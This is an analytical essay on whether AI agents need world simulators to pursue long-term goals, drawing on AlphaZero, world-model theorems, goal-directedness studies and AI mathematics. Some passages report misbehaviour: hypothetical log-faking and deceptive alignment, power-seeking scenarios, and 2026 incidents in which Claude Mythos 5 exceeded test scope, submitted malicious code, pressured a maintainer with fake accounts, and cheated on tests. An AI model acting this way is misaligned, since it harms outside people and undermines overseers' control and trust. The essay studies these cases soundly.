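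Good pinball players rarely need to predict a long series of bounces. According to *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Nobody can plan a shot that depends on the tenth bounce, but good players catch the ball on a flipper, aim for a ramp that brings it back, and keep it away from the disks. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds if they adjust what they do every day.

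AlphaZero and LeCun's proposed agent also plan afresh before every action. Such an agent needs its predictions to stay accurate until it can next correct course, so it can benefit from lookahead every day even if it cannot foresee next year. Small gains in foresight can also give a large advantage in a contest. One commenter gave the example of an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy.

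### The scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman look for evidence of their claim in human careers. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to long-term strategy, leaders should come from the top 0.1% on tests of that ability, about three standard deviations above average. They take their figures from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used the tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army.

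| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
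| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on tests of cognitive ability. Barak and Edelman infer that long-horizon jobs depend less on cognitive ability than medicine or law does.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, called this the weakest part of the essay. A CEO also needs experience and other abilities that these tests measure badly. Another commenter argued that if success takes intelligence, charisma and luck, most successful CEOs will be only fairly intelligent, even if extra intelligence always helps, because very few people are exceptional in all three. The table gives this reading some support, since CEOs' scores rise with the size of the company. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, another study of Swedish data, also found that more able CEOs ran larger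 firms and earned more, though the effect was not very large.

Several people objected that the range of human ability is narrow compared with what an AI might reach. If all human long-term planners are close together on that wider scale, luck and circumstance could easily decide which of them succeeds, and we could learn little from their scores about a much better planner. One of the essay's two authors conceded in the comments that they could not rule out a jump in performance at an IQ of, say, 1,000, but saw no evidence for one.

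They have a theoretical reason for not expecting one. A computer above a certain threshold of complexity is *universal*, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. They think human societies passed a similar threshold with language, after which no individual's intelligence limited what people could achieve together. Kosoy replied that one universal computer can still be vastly more efficient than another. That seems right, and in a timed contest, efficiency may matter as much as what a system could eventually compute.

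### Training on short tasks

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term goals would be hard to train. Suppose an agent receives its reward only after a long series of actions, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will get through 10 steps about 60% of the time, but through 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time, so it will almost never receive a reward to learn from. AlphaZero can learn from delayed rewards because a chess player has few legal moves and a program can return to any position and try again. Barak and Edelman point out that an agent in the real world cannot do this. The agent therefore lacks AlphaZero's practice, but a world model might provide it even if the model's long-range predictions were poor.

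They conclude that companies will train many powerful systems on short objectives, and that these systems will not reliably develop long-term goals unless those goals help with the short objectives. Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of human text. If GPT-3 were maximizing its predictive success over a whole page, it could fill the page with the word "blah". The first few would be bad predictions, but after about ten, each further one would be easy to predict. GPT-3 does not do this because its training rewarded each prediction on its own, not for making later words easier to predict.

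Christiano replied that short tasks can still produce longer-horizon behaviour. He imagined a company that trains an AI to write software and scores each program on how it performs in the first hour. The AI might learn to fake the logs or hide users' complaints. When the company discovers this weeks later, it adds the cases to the training data as examples of what not to do. The AI may then learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that will still be undiscovered weeks later. In the second case, the company has trained it to care about events well beyond the first hour. Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance that this would become a significant problem under the training methods of the time.

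Christiano also described deceptive alignment, in which an AI that already has a long-term goal performs well in training so that training won't change the goal. He put the chance of this becoming a serious and stubborn problem at about 25%. Edelman answered that businesses would have strong financial reasons to deal with tampering. He added that deceptive alignment would have to happen almost every time for the claim that only AIs with long-term goals are powerful to hold. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous but did not think the problem would go away.

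Sam Marks, another commenter, suggested that an agent could pursue a long-term goal by repeating short tasks. It would write the best plan it could for long-term profit, carry out the first step and write a new plan. It could learn in training to write such plans by imitating human ones, without waiting years for each result. In an exchange on *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments, Edelman said that he would still call this a long-term goal because long-term results determine whether it succeeds. His use of the term is fair, but he concedes by it that an agent could pursue such a goal without training on tasks that last for years.

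Marks also argued that pursuing a long-term goal does not require superhuman long-term planning. An agent that cannot tell which plan will work can gather money and influence, which help with almost any plan, and wait for an opportunity. Edelman asked why an AI would be more likely to seize power this way than a group of people assisted by short-term AIs. He suggested that if neither side plans much better than the other, the coordination and deterrence that already keep ambitious people in check might also work on AI systems.

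AlphaZero partly supports Marks's argument. It rarely searches to the end of the game and relies on its value function to identify promising positions. An agent in business might likewise look a few weeks ahead and prefer outcomes that leave it with more cash and more allies. Barak's simple baseline for the distant future could even serve as its value function. The essay therefore makes a good case against intricate ten-year plans, but a much weaker one against an agent that pursues a ten-year goal through a series of short plans.

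### A world bigger than the agent

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how quickly predictions lose accuracy, which is an empirical question. Three other arguments are about how any agent relates to its world.

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, hypothesize that in many decision problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent cannot observe the whole state of the world or store the right action or value for every state, so it has to approximate. Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers improve, partly because the world contains other agents, which will have better computers too.

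An agent should therefore keep learning for as long as it acts. For example, a delivery robot with limited memory does better by learning this week's roadworks and forgetting last month's than by trying to learn one route plan for every week. Researchers call this *tracking*, as opposed to converging on a final solution.

Lookahead can still be useful under the hypothesis, though it cannot be perfect. Chess is already too big for AlphaZero's network to store a value for every position, and search helps because the network's guesses are imperfect. But the rules of chess can be written down exactly, whereas an agent in a big world has to approximate the rules as well as the values. Grimm and colleagues showed in their work on value equivalence that a model can leave out a great deal and still support good plans. Sutton evidently sees no conflict between the hypothesis and planning either. In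 the early 1990s he proposed Dyna, in which an agent learns a model from experience and plans with it, and he has continued to advocate agents of this kind. For world models, the hypothesis mainly implies that a company cannot train one once and expect it to stay accurate.

### Unknown unknowns

Joel Lehman and colleagues make a different complaint in *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025). The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the odds (as in a lottery), from uncertainty, where they have no odds to work with (as with the effect of an invention nobody has thought of yet).

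Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a problem as a fixed set of states and actions, with fixed probabilities for what follows each action and a reward to maximize on average. Lehman and colleagues argue that this description assumes there are no unknown unknowns. An agent gets no reward for being ready for events that never occur in training. For example, in early 2025 they thought it very ambitious to expect a self-driving car trained only in the United States to drive in Britain without further training, though human drivers do this on holiday.

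Evolution, by contrast, has no model of the future. It produces many different organisms, and those that cannot cope die out. Over billions of years, this has favoured lineages that survive surprises, and some species even thrive on continents where their ancestors never lived.

Suppose the purchasing agent from the first section can buy every part from one factory, or pay 5% more to spread its orders over three. If its world model includes no factory closures, buying from one factory scores better in every rollout, and more rollouts or a deeper search will not change that. A planner that optimizes hard for the events in its model tends to cut whatever is useful only in other events, such as spare stock and second suppliers.

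This is a strong objection to trusting a planner's confidence, but lookahead can still help. Comparing prices is still informative for the agent in the many weeks when no factory closes. Its designers can also require it to keep reserves without knowing what they will be for. And a model trained on a large share of what people have written will cover many fires, strikes and wars, so fewer events are unknown to it than to an agent that has only practised in one environment.

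### An agent inside its own world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, explain the third argument in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees through a screen and affects only by pressing buttons. Because he is outside the game, he could in principle hold a complete model of it in his head. Emmy lives in the real world and is made of the same material as everything around her. Her head is a small part of the world she wants to model, and a complete model would have to include her head and the model inside it.

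AlphaZero is in Alexei's position, because nothing on a chessboard represents the computer choosing the moves. AIXI is also in that position. It assumes that the true environment is one of the computable programs on its list, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world containing it would not be on the list.

When none of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent can become confident in a false one, which can do more harm than slightly vaguer predictions would. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 100 flips, a lead of ten heads or ten tails is quite normal, and would give the agent odds of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis. Later flips could make it equally sure of the other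 one. A planner that relied on these beliefs would bet heavily on the next flip despite having no advantage.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe the difficulty of reasoning about one's own choices. A planner compares what would happen if it took each of several actions, but a complete model of the world would already include the action the planner will take, so it is unclear what the model should predict for the others. This problem does not arise in chess, because AlphaZero's simulator accepts any legal move and does not predict which one AlphaZero will choose.

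An agent embedded in its world cannot model that world completely, so its lookahead cannot be perfect, but it can still be useful. People are embedded too, and they plan journeys and harvests with models that leave out almost everything, including most of what goes on in their own heads. How much an agent loses by leaving itself out of its model depends on how much it affects the events it is predicting. A small investor can treat share prices as external, as Alexei treats his game. A fund large enough to move the market has to predict how other traders will respond to its trades, and some of those traders will be trying to predict the fund.

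## The case that agents pursue goals without a simulator

On both of the views so far, a simulator of the real world is something people would have to build and attach to an agent, though the views differ on how much it would help. On a third view, an agent can pursue goals very effectively without a separate simulator, because it learns what it needs to know about the world while it learns to act. If this view is right, the lack of a simulator doesn't protect people from such agents, and adding a good one may change little.

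The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a radical version of this view in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep sensing and reacting without any internal picture of its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not its designers planned for one. This is close to the opposite of Brooks's claim, but it supports the third view because it means that an agent learns the model in the course of becoming competent.

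### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues describe an environment by its transition probabilities. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and a world model is an estimate of every such P. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities never change;
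- the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together, and a goal can also be a choice between chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

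The last assumption is that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n, it must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

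Suppose pressing a button brings a lift within a minute with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to recover that number from a robot's choices alone. She gives the robot the goal of pressing the button ten times and correctly predicting whether the lift will come within a minute more than r times. The robot makes its prediction with its first action, such as turning left for yes or right for no. It can't influence the lift after that, so it should predict the likelier result.

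| Threshold r | Chance of "at most r" | Chance of "more than r" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

An optimal robot switches its choice at r = 7, the median number of times the lift comes in ten presses, so the researcher estimates the probability as 0.7. The match is partly luck, since any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce a switch at 7, but with 100 presses the range would be about a tenth as wide. The researcher needs only the robot's first action at each threshold and never has to watch it press the button. She can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

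A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, it may pick the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely as the better one. It can therefore choose wrongly at 6 and 7 but not at 5 or 8, so its first switch will come at 6, 7 or 8.

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ always satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the lift example, the error is at most 0.065 for an agent that is optimal on goals up to depth 101. The same bound holds at depth 1,001 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one (δ = 0.9). So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model of its environment if it has some success at long enough goals.

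Relative to an event's probability, the bound is much looser for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for the optimal agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard and still know almost nothing about events like the factory closure that ruined the purchasing agent's plan in the last section.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. To get the lift quickly, such an agent needs to know that pressing the button works better than waiting, but not whether it works 70% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues construct a next-step agent that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can learn anything about those probabilities from its behaviour. A single goal, even a long one, isn't enough for the proof either, because the method changes the goal and observes how the agent's choice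 changes. AlphaZero's network has only ever had one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the competence assumption, since each failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

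### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

Most real agents don't see the whole state, and many act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomize, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, but the researcher learns nothing from its choices. When the failure rate is below one half, the error still shrinks with 1/√n, though the bound is looser. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomize. For example, the researcher can offer the robot a choice between three arrivals of the lift in a row and five failures in a row, and vary the two numbers.

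The extension to partial observability is less impressive than it sounds. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually press the button often enough. It only has to get the first choice right, and it can achieve the goal without knowing where it is or whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that this works because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they referred to what the robot observes, a robot in a building where every room looked the same could act optimally and know nothing about the lift. The result might also fail if the robot were penalized for taking too long.

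*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids the first problem by having the agent bet on future observations. In each test, the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a given sequence of actions. Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average, and proves that it must then get most of the bets right when one outcome is much more likely than the other. One bet reveals only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. If a researcher offers it a lottery as an alternative to the bet and varies the lottery's odds, its choices reveal the probability it assigns to the outcome. The agent also needs memory. If two suppliers look identical today but their past deliveries make opposite bets correct, it has to remember those deliveries to tell the suppliers apart.

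However, these results apply only to what the tests cover. For example, an agent can do well at ordering office supplies a month ahead without a model of next year's supply chain. The theorems make it likely that a very general agent knows a lot about the world, but they don't show that today's agents are that general.

### Having a model without searching it

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, but they say explicitly that they don't prove the agent uses it to plan. If an enormous printed table listed the best action for every goal and situation, the researcher could run her lift procedure on it and recover 0.7, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction or comparison. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether an agent chooses actions by their predicted consequences, which is one of the four parts of AlphaZero-like goal pursuit.

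Richens and colleagues also give some support to people who think the world is too open. They argue that an agent has no guarantee of achieving long goals in a domain whose workings it cannot feasibly learn. It would have to keep learning as it acted, and could learn only as fast as the world responded. An agent doesn't need a separate simulator, but to achieve long and varied goals it needs much of the knowledge a simulator would contain.

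### Strong play without lookahead

Game-playing agents show how much a policy can achieve without explicit search. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight for most of an hour. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Both chose actions directly from what they observed, without first simulating alternatives.

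AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did, however, practise extensively in the real game software, which is an exact simulator of the game. AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then played against versions of itself, while OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. Their success is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need lookahead when it acts, but it is no evidence that an agent could succeed without practice.

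Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a chess network on 10 million games, using about 15 billion evaluations of legal moves by the Stockfish engine. Playing without search, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But Stockfish had produced the evaluations by searching, so the network learned to approximate the results of search done in advance.

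A network may also learn to look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They chose positions where the best move depends on a follow-up and altered the network's internal activity one square at a time. Altering the square where the player's follow-up move would land disrupted the network's choice unusually badly. A simple decoder could also read that later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Because the study used positions where lookahead would matter, the network may rely on it much less elsewhere. But nobody programmed lookahead into the network, so the lack of a search procedure is weak evidence that an agent doesn't consider consequences.

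This evidence gives more support to the claim that an agent's lack of a simulator doesn't protect anyone than to the claim that getting one would change little. For example, AlphaGo Zero's trained network was still far stronger with search than without it.

### How long and how hard language-model agents work

An agent built on a language model usually writes some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and continues. Its reasoning may include predictions, but the agent finds out whether they are right by acting.

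METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task such agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon, though it measures how long the task takes a person, not how far ahead the agent plans. The best model in METR's March 2025 results had a time horizon of just under an hour. In February 2026, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The uncertainty range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test set. Stronger models have come out since.

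Agents can therefore keep working toward one goal for many steps without a simulator of their surroundings. But finishing a long task shows ability, and an able agent might still not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for a given goal:

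goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. A separate task tests how well the model can measure. Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average, the model measures well enough to reach 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm over random choice when it could have gained 3 cm.

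Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a worse tower than it could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

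These models are old now, but the result still counts against the view that agents fall short because they lack a simulator. A world of five blocks is very easy to predict, so poor foresight can hardly explain why a model didn't measure twice. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training models to keep answers short or finish quickly may compete with the stated goal. If that's right, a better world model wouldn't have made these agents pursue the goal much more persistently.

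*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examined a model's internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had to move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to reach a goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map of the grid and plans of several moves from the model's internal activity. The longer plans were easiest to decode before the model wrote out its reasoning. Afterwards, its activity mostly reflected the next move.

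When the door was removed and the key left in place, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. In another set of grids, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. This looks like a habit, perhaps learned from games where keys are useful. It might also be a mistake about consequences, since the instructions explained what keys and doors do and the model may have predicted that it would need a key.

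### The incidents of 2026

The strongest evidence that agents pursue goals at the expense of other things comes from security tests that went wrong. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

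Cyber Daily reports that AISI set up the test tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI thinks this pushed the models toward more transgressive solutions. The flaw probably affected the results, but an agent that gave up easily would have stopped instead of trying these.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

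Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic stresses that they kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, never hid evidence and sometimes tried to end the task. The company treats this as a sign that the misbehaviour was narrow. Their persistence is also what one would expect from an agent that pursues its assigned goal too hard. But their attempts to end the task distinguish them from AlphaZero, which never abandons a game because winning might hurt somebody.

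### Habit or choice by consequences

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the agents chose their actions for their consequences, since they may have been imitating text they had read. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced blackmail attempts by Claude to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. The fake accounts in the AISI incident also have a human precedent. Before people discovered a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024, several apparently fake accounts had pressured its maintainer to share control. A model that has read about that case could copy the tactic rather than invent it.

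Another possible explanation is habit learned through reinforcement learning. If an agent has practised on thousands of exercises in which every target was simulated and persistence was rewarded, it may keep attacking any target it can reach. AISI found that every model in one analysis of its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models didn't cheat more often. It concluded that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour. That fits the habit explanation, but training could equally affect how much weight an agent gives to rules when it compares consequences.

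Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by changing the value of the outcome, a test Everitt and colleagues mention. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing when it is no longer hungry, it is acting from habit. Anthropic did something similar when it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. After the edit, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm and attacked anyway. But harm to outsiders was a side effect, and an agent that considered only the consequences for its task would also have ignored it. A better test would be to tell the agent midway that finding the data no longer counts for anything, and see whether it continues.

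The answer affects what a good world model would add. An agent that acts mainly from habit and imitation will repeat what worked in training, and searching a simulator could make it choose actions by their consequences for the first time. An agent that already compares consequences would mostly get better at doing so. The agent in the worst AISI run looks more like the second kind, because creating accounts to pressure a maintainer makes sense only as a step toward getting the code accepted. But a plan the agent had imitated would have the same structure, so a single run can't settle the question.

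## What happened in real domains with exact simulators or checkers

If a missing simulator is what keeps AI agents from pursuing goals as AlphaZero does, AlphaZero-like strength should appear wherever an exact simulator exists. Mathematics and programming are good places to look, because computers can often check results there without error. But a checker is not necessarily a simulator. AlphaZero's search can use its simulator at every step, whereas a checker only judges a finished result, much as a combination lock opens only for the complete, correct combination. An agent can use a checker to learn by trial and error from complete attempts, but the checker doesn't help it predict where a single step will lead.

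### AlphaProof: mathematics as a board game

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, is both an exact simulator of proving and a checker of finished proofs. The user states a theorem and then enters commands called tactics, which are the moves in the simulator. After each one, Lean either returns an error or lists the goals that remain to be proved. For example, in a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a tactic might split the problem into the case where n is even and the case where n is odd, and Lean would then list two goals. When no goals remain, the proof is complete and correct.

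Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to play this game. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines a neural network with a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. The network suggests tactics and estimates how promising each state is. A tactic is text that can contain any formula, so the search can't list every legal move and considers only a sample from the network. AlphaProof has no opponent, but *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a tactic that splits a problem creates an "AND node", where every goal needs a proof. The value of a split therefore depends on its hardest goal, much as the value of a chess move depends on the opponent's best reply.

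A prover needs many different problems to practise on, whereas every game of chess starts from the same position. DeepMind's researchers used a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Some translations were bound to be wrong, but AlphaProof can still practise by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. When working on the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates millions of variants, such as special cases, and trains on them before returning to the original.

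AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that their score was at the level of a silver medallist. AlphaProof solved three of the four and took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. People also had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof.

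That is impressive, but it isn't AlphaZero-like strength. Lean had existed for about a decade by then, so mathematics had an exact simulator for years before any AI could use it well. AlphaZero's method then reached the level of a very good teenage contestant. A year later, *Aristotle* (2025) reported a gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems by a system that still searched for proofs in Lean but also reasoned informally, as a person would, to find useful intermediate results. Tree search remains common in this field. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a line of provers that try tactics and backtrack when the tactics fail.

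### AlphaEvolve: keeping whatever scores best

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, works without a simulator of its steps. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. A language model proposes changes to the program, and the scoring function runs and grades each new version. Some of the better versions go back to the language model as starting points for the next round, as described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The language model itself doesn't learn anything about the problem. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), all the discovery happens without further training.

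AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needs 49. A program can check such a result exactly by expanding the formulas and counting the multiplications. In other problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer instead of evolving the answer directly. The scoring function runs each program for a fixed amount of time and scores the best answer it finds.

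AlphaEvolve makes a change and runs the program to get its score, rather than predicting the score. This works because running a bad program takes only a little computing time and harms nobody, so predicting the result first would save very little. The purchasing agent from earlier sections can't try ten thousand contracts with suppliers and keep the best one. A simulator would be far more valuable to this agent than to AlphaEvolve, because the agent could use it to test many contracts without committing to any of them.

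Progress is not guaranteed even when each attempt takes little effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* warns that the process can get stuck in loops where the score gradually rises by chance without any useful change.

### DeepSeek's failed tree search

A language model writing an answer already has a kind of exact simulator. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. Predicting the next state takes almost no computation and is never wrong. If the question has a known answer, there is also a checker, so AlphaZero's method should be easy to apply.

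The Chinese company DeepSeek tried AlphaZero's approach while developing its reasoning model R1, but reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it could not make it work at scale. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into steps and used tree search, guided by a value model, to explore different steps. It then trained both models on the answers the search found, hoping for the same cycle of improvement as in AlphaZero.

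DeepSeek blamed the size of the search space and the difficulty of training the value model. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 43,000 possible sequences of three moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens can continue a text by three tokens in about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but the model could then get stuck on an answer that was better than similar answers and still not good.

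The value model guided every step of the search. While developing R1, DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge unfinished reasoning accurately enough to start the cycle of improvement. This is probably hard because an argument that looks wrong halfway through may later correct itself. Search did help when DeepSeek used it only to answer questions, with a value model it had already trained.

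Plain reinforcement learning worked much better. The model wrote a group of complete answers to each question, a program checked them, and training made each answer more or less likely according to

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The method uses no search tree or value function. Training with it raised the accuracy of R1-Zero, an early version of R1, on a 2024 American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

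DeepSeek therefore had an exact simulator and a checker, but only the checker helped much. A defender of the missing-simulator view can reply that adding a token to a text is a trivial kind of simulation, because it doesn't show whether the argument is sound. That's fair, and it helps explain why AlphaProof succeeded with tree search. Lean rejects invalid steps and lists what remains to be proved, which gives the network much more information about its progress. But if this reply is right, an exact simulator isn't enough unless a network can also learn which of its states are promising. DeepSeek's failure is also only one company's experience in early 2025, and is weak evidence about what a better value model could do.

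### The mathematics of 2026

AI went far beyond Olympiad problems in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not from a system "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". In September, OpenAI followed with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the company's announcement that a group of agents produced the proof, and says OpenAI verified it in Lean.

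Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 significant mathematical results that OpenAI released at once in October. AI also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

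OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true together. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million output tokens. The paper gives no sign of a tree search. At the speed of its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero would have searched 14 million positions in under four minutes. Tokens and positions aren't equivalent, but the small number suggests that the model found its algorithm by choosing well what to try rather than by trying an enormous number of possibilities.

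Then, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. A person directed much of this search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started it in an easier setting, then moved it to another that looked suitable for combining two ideas. Claude contributed an essential idea near the end.

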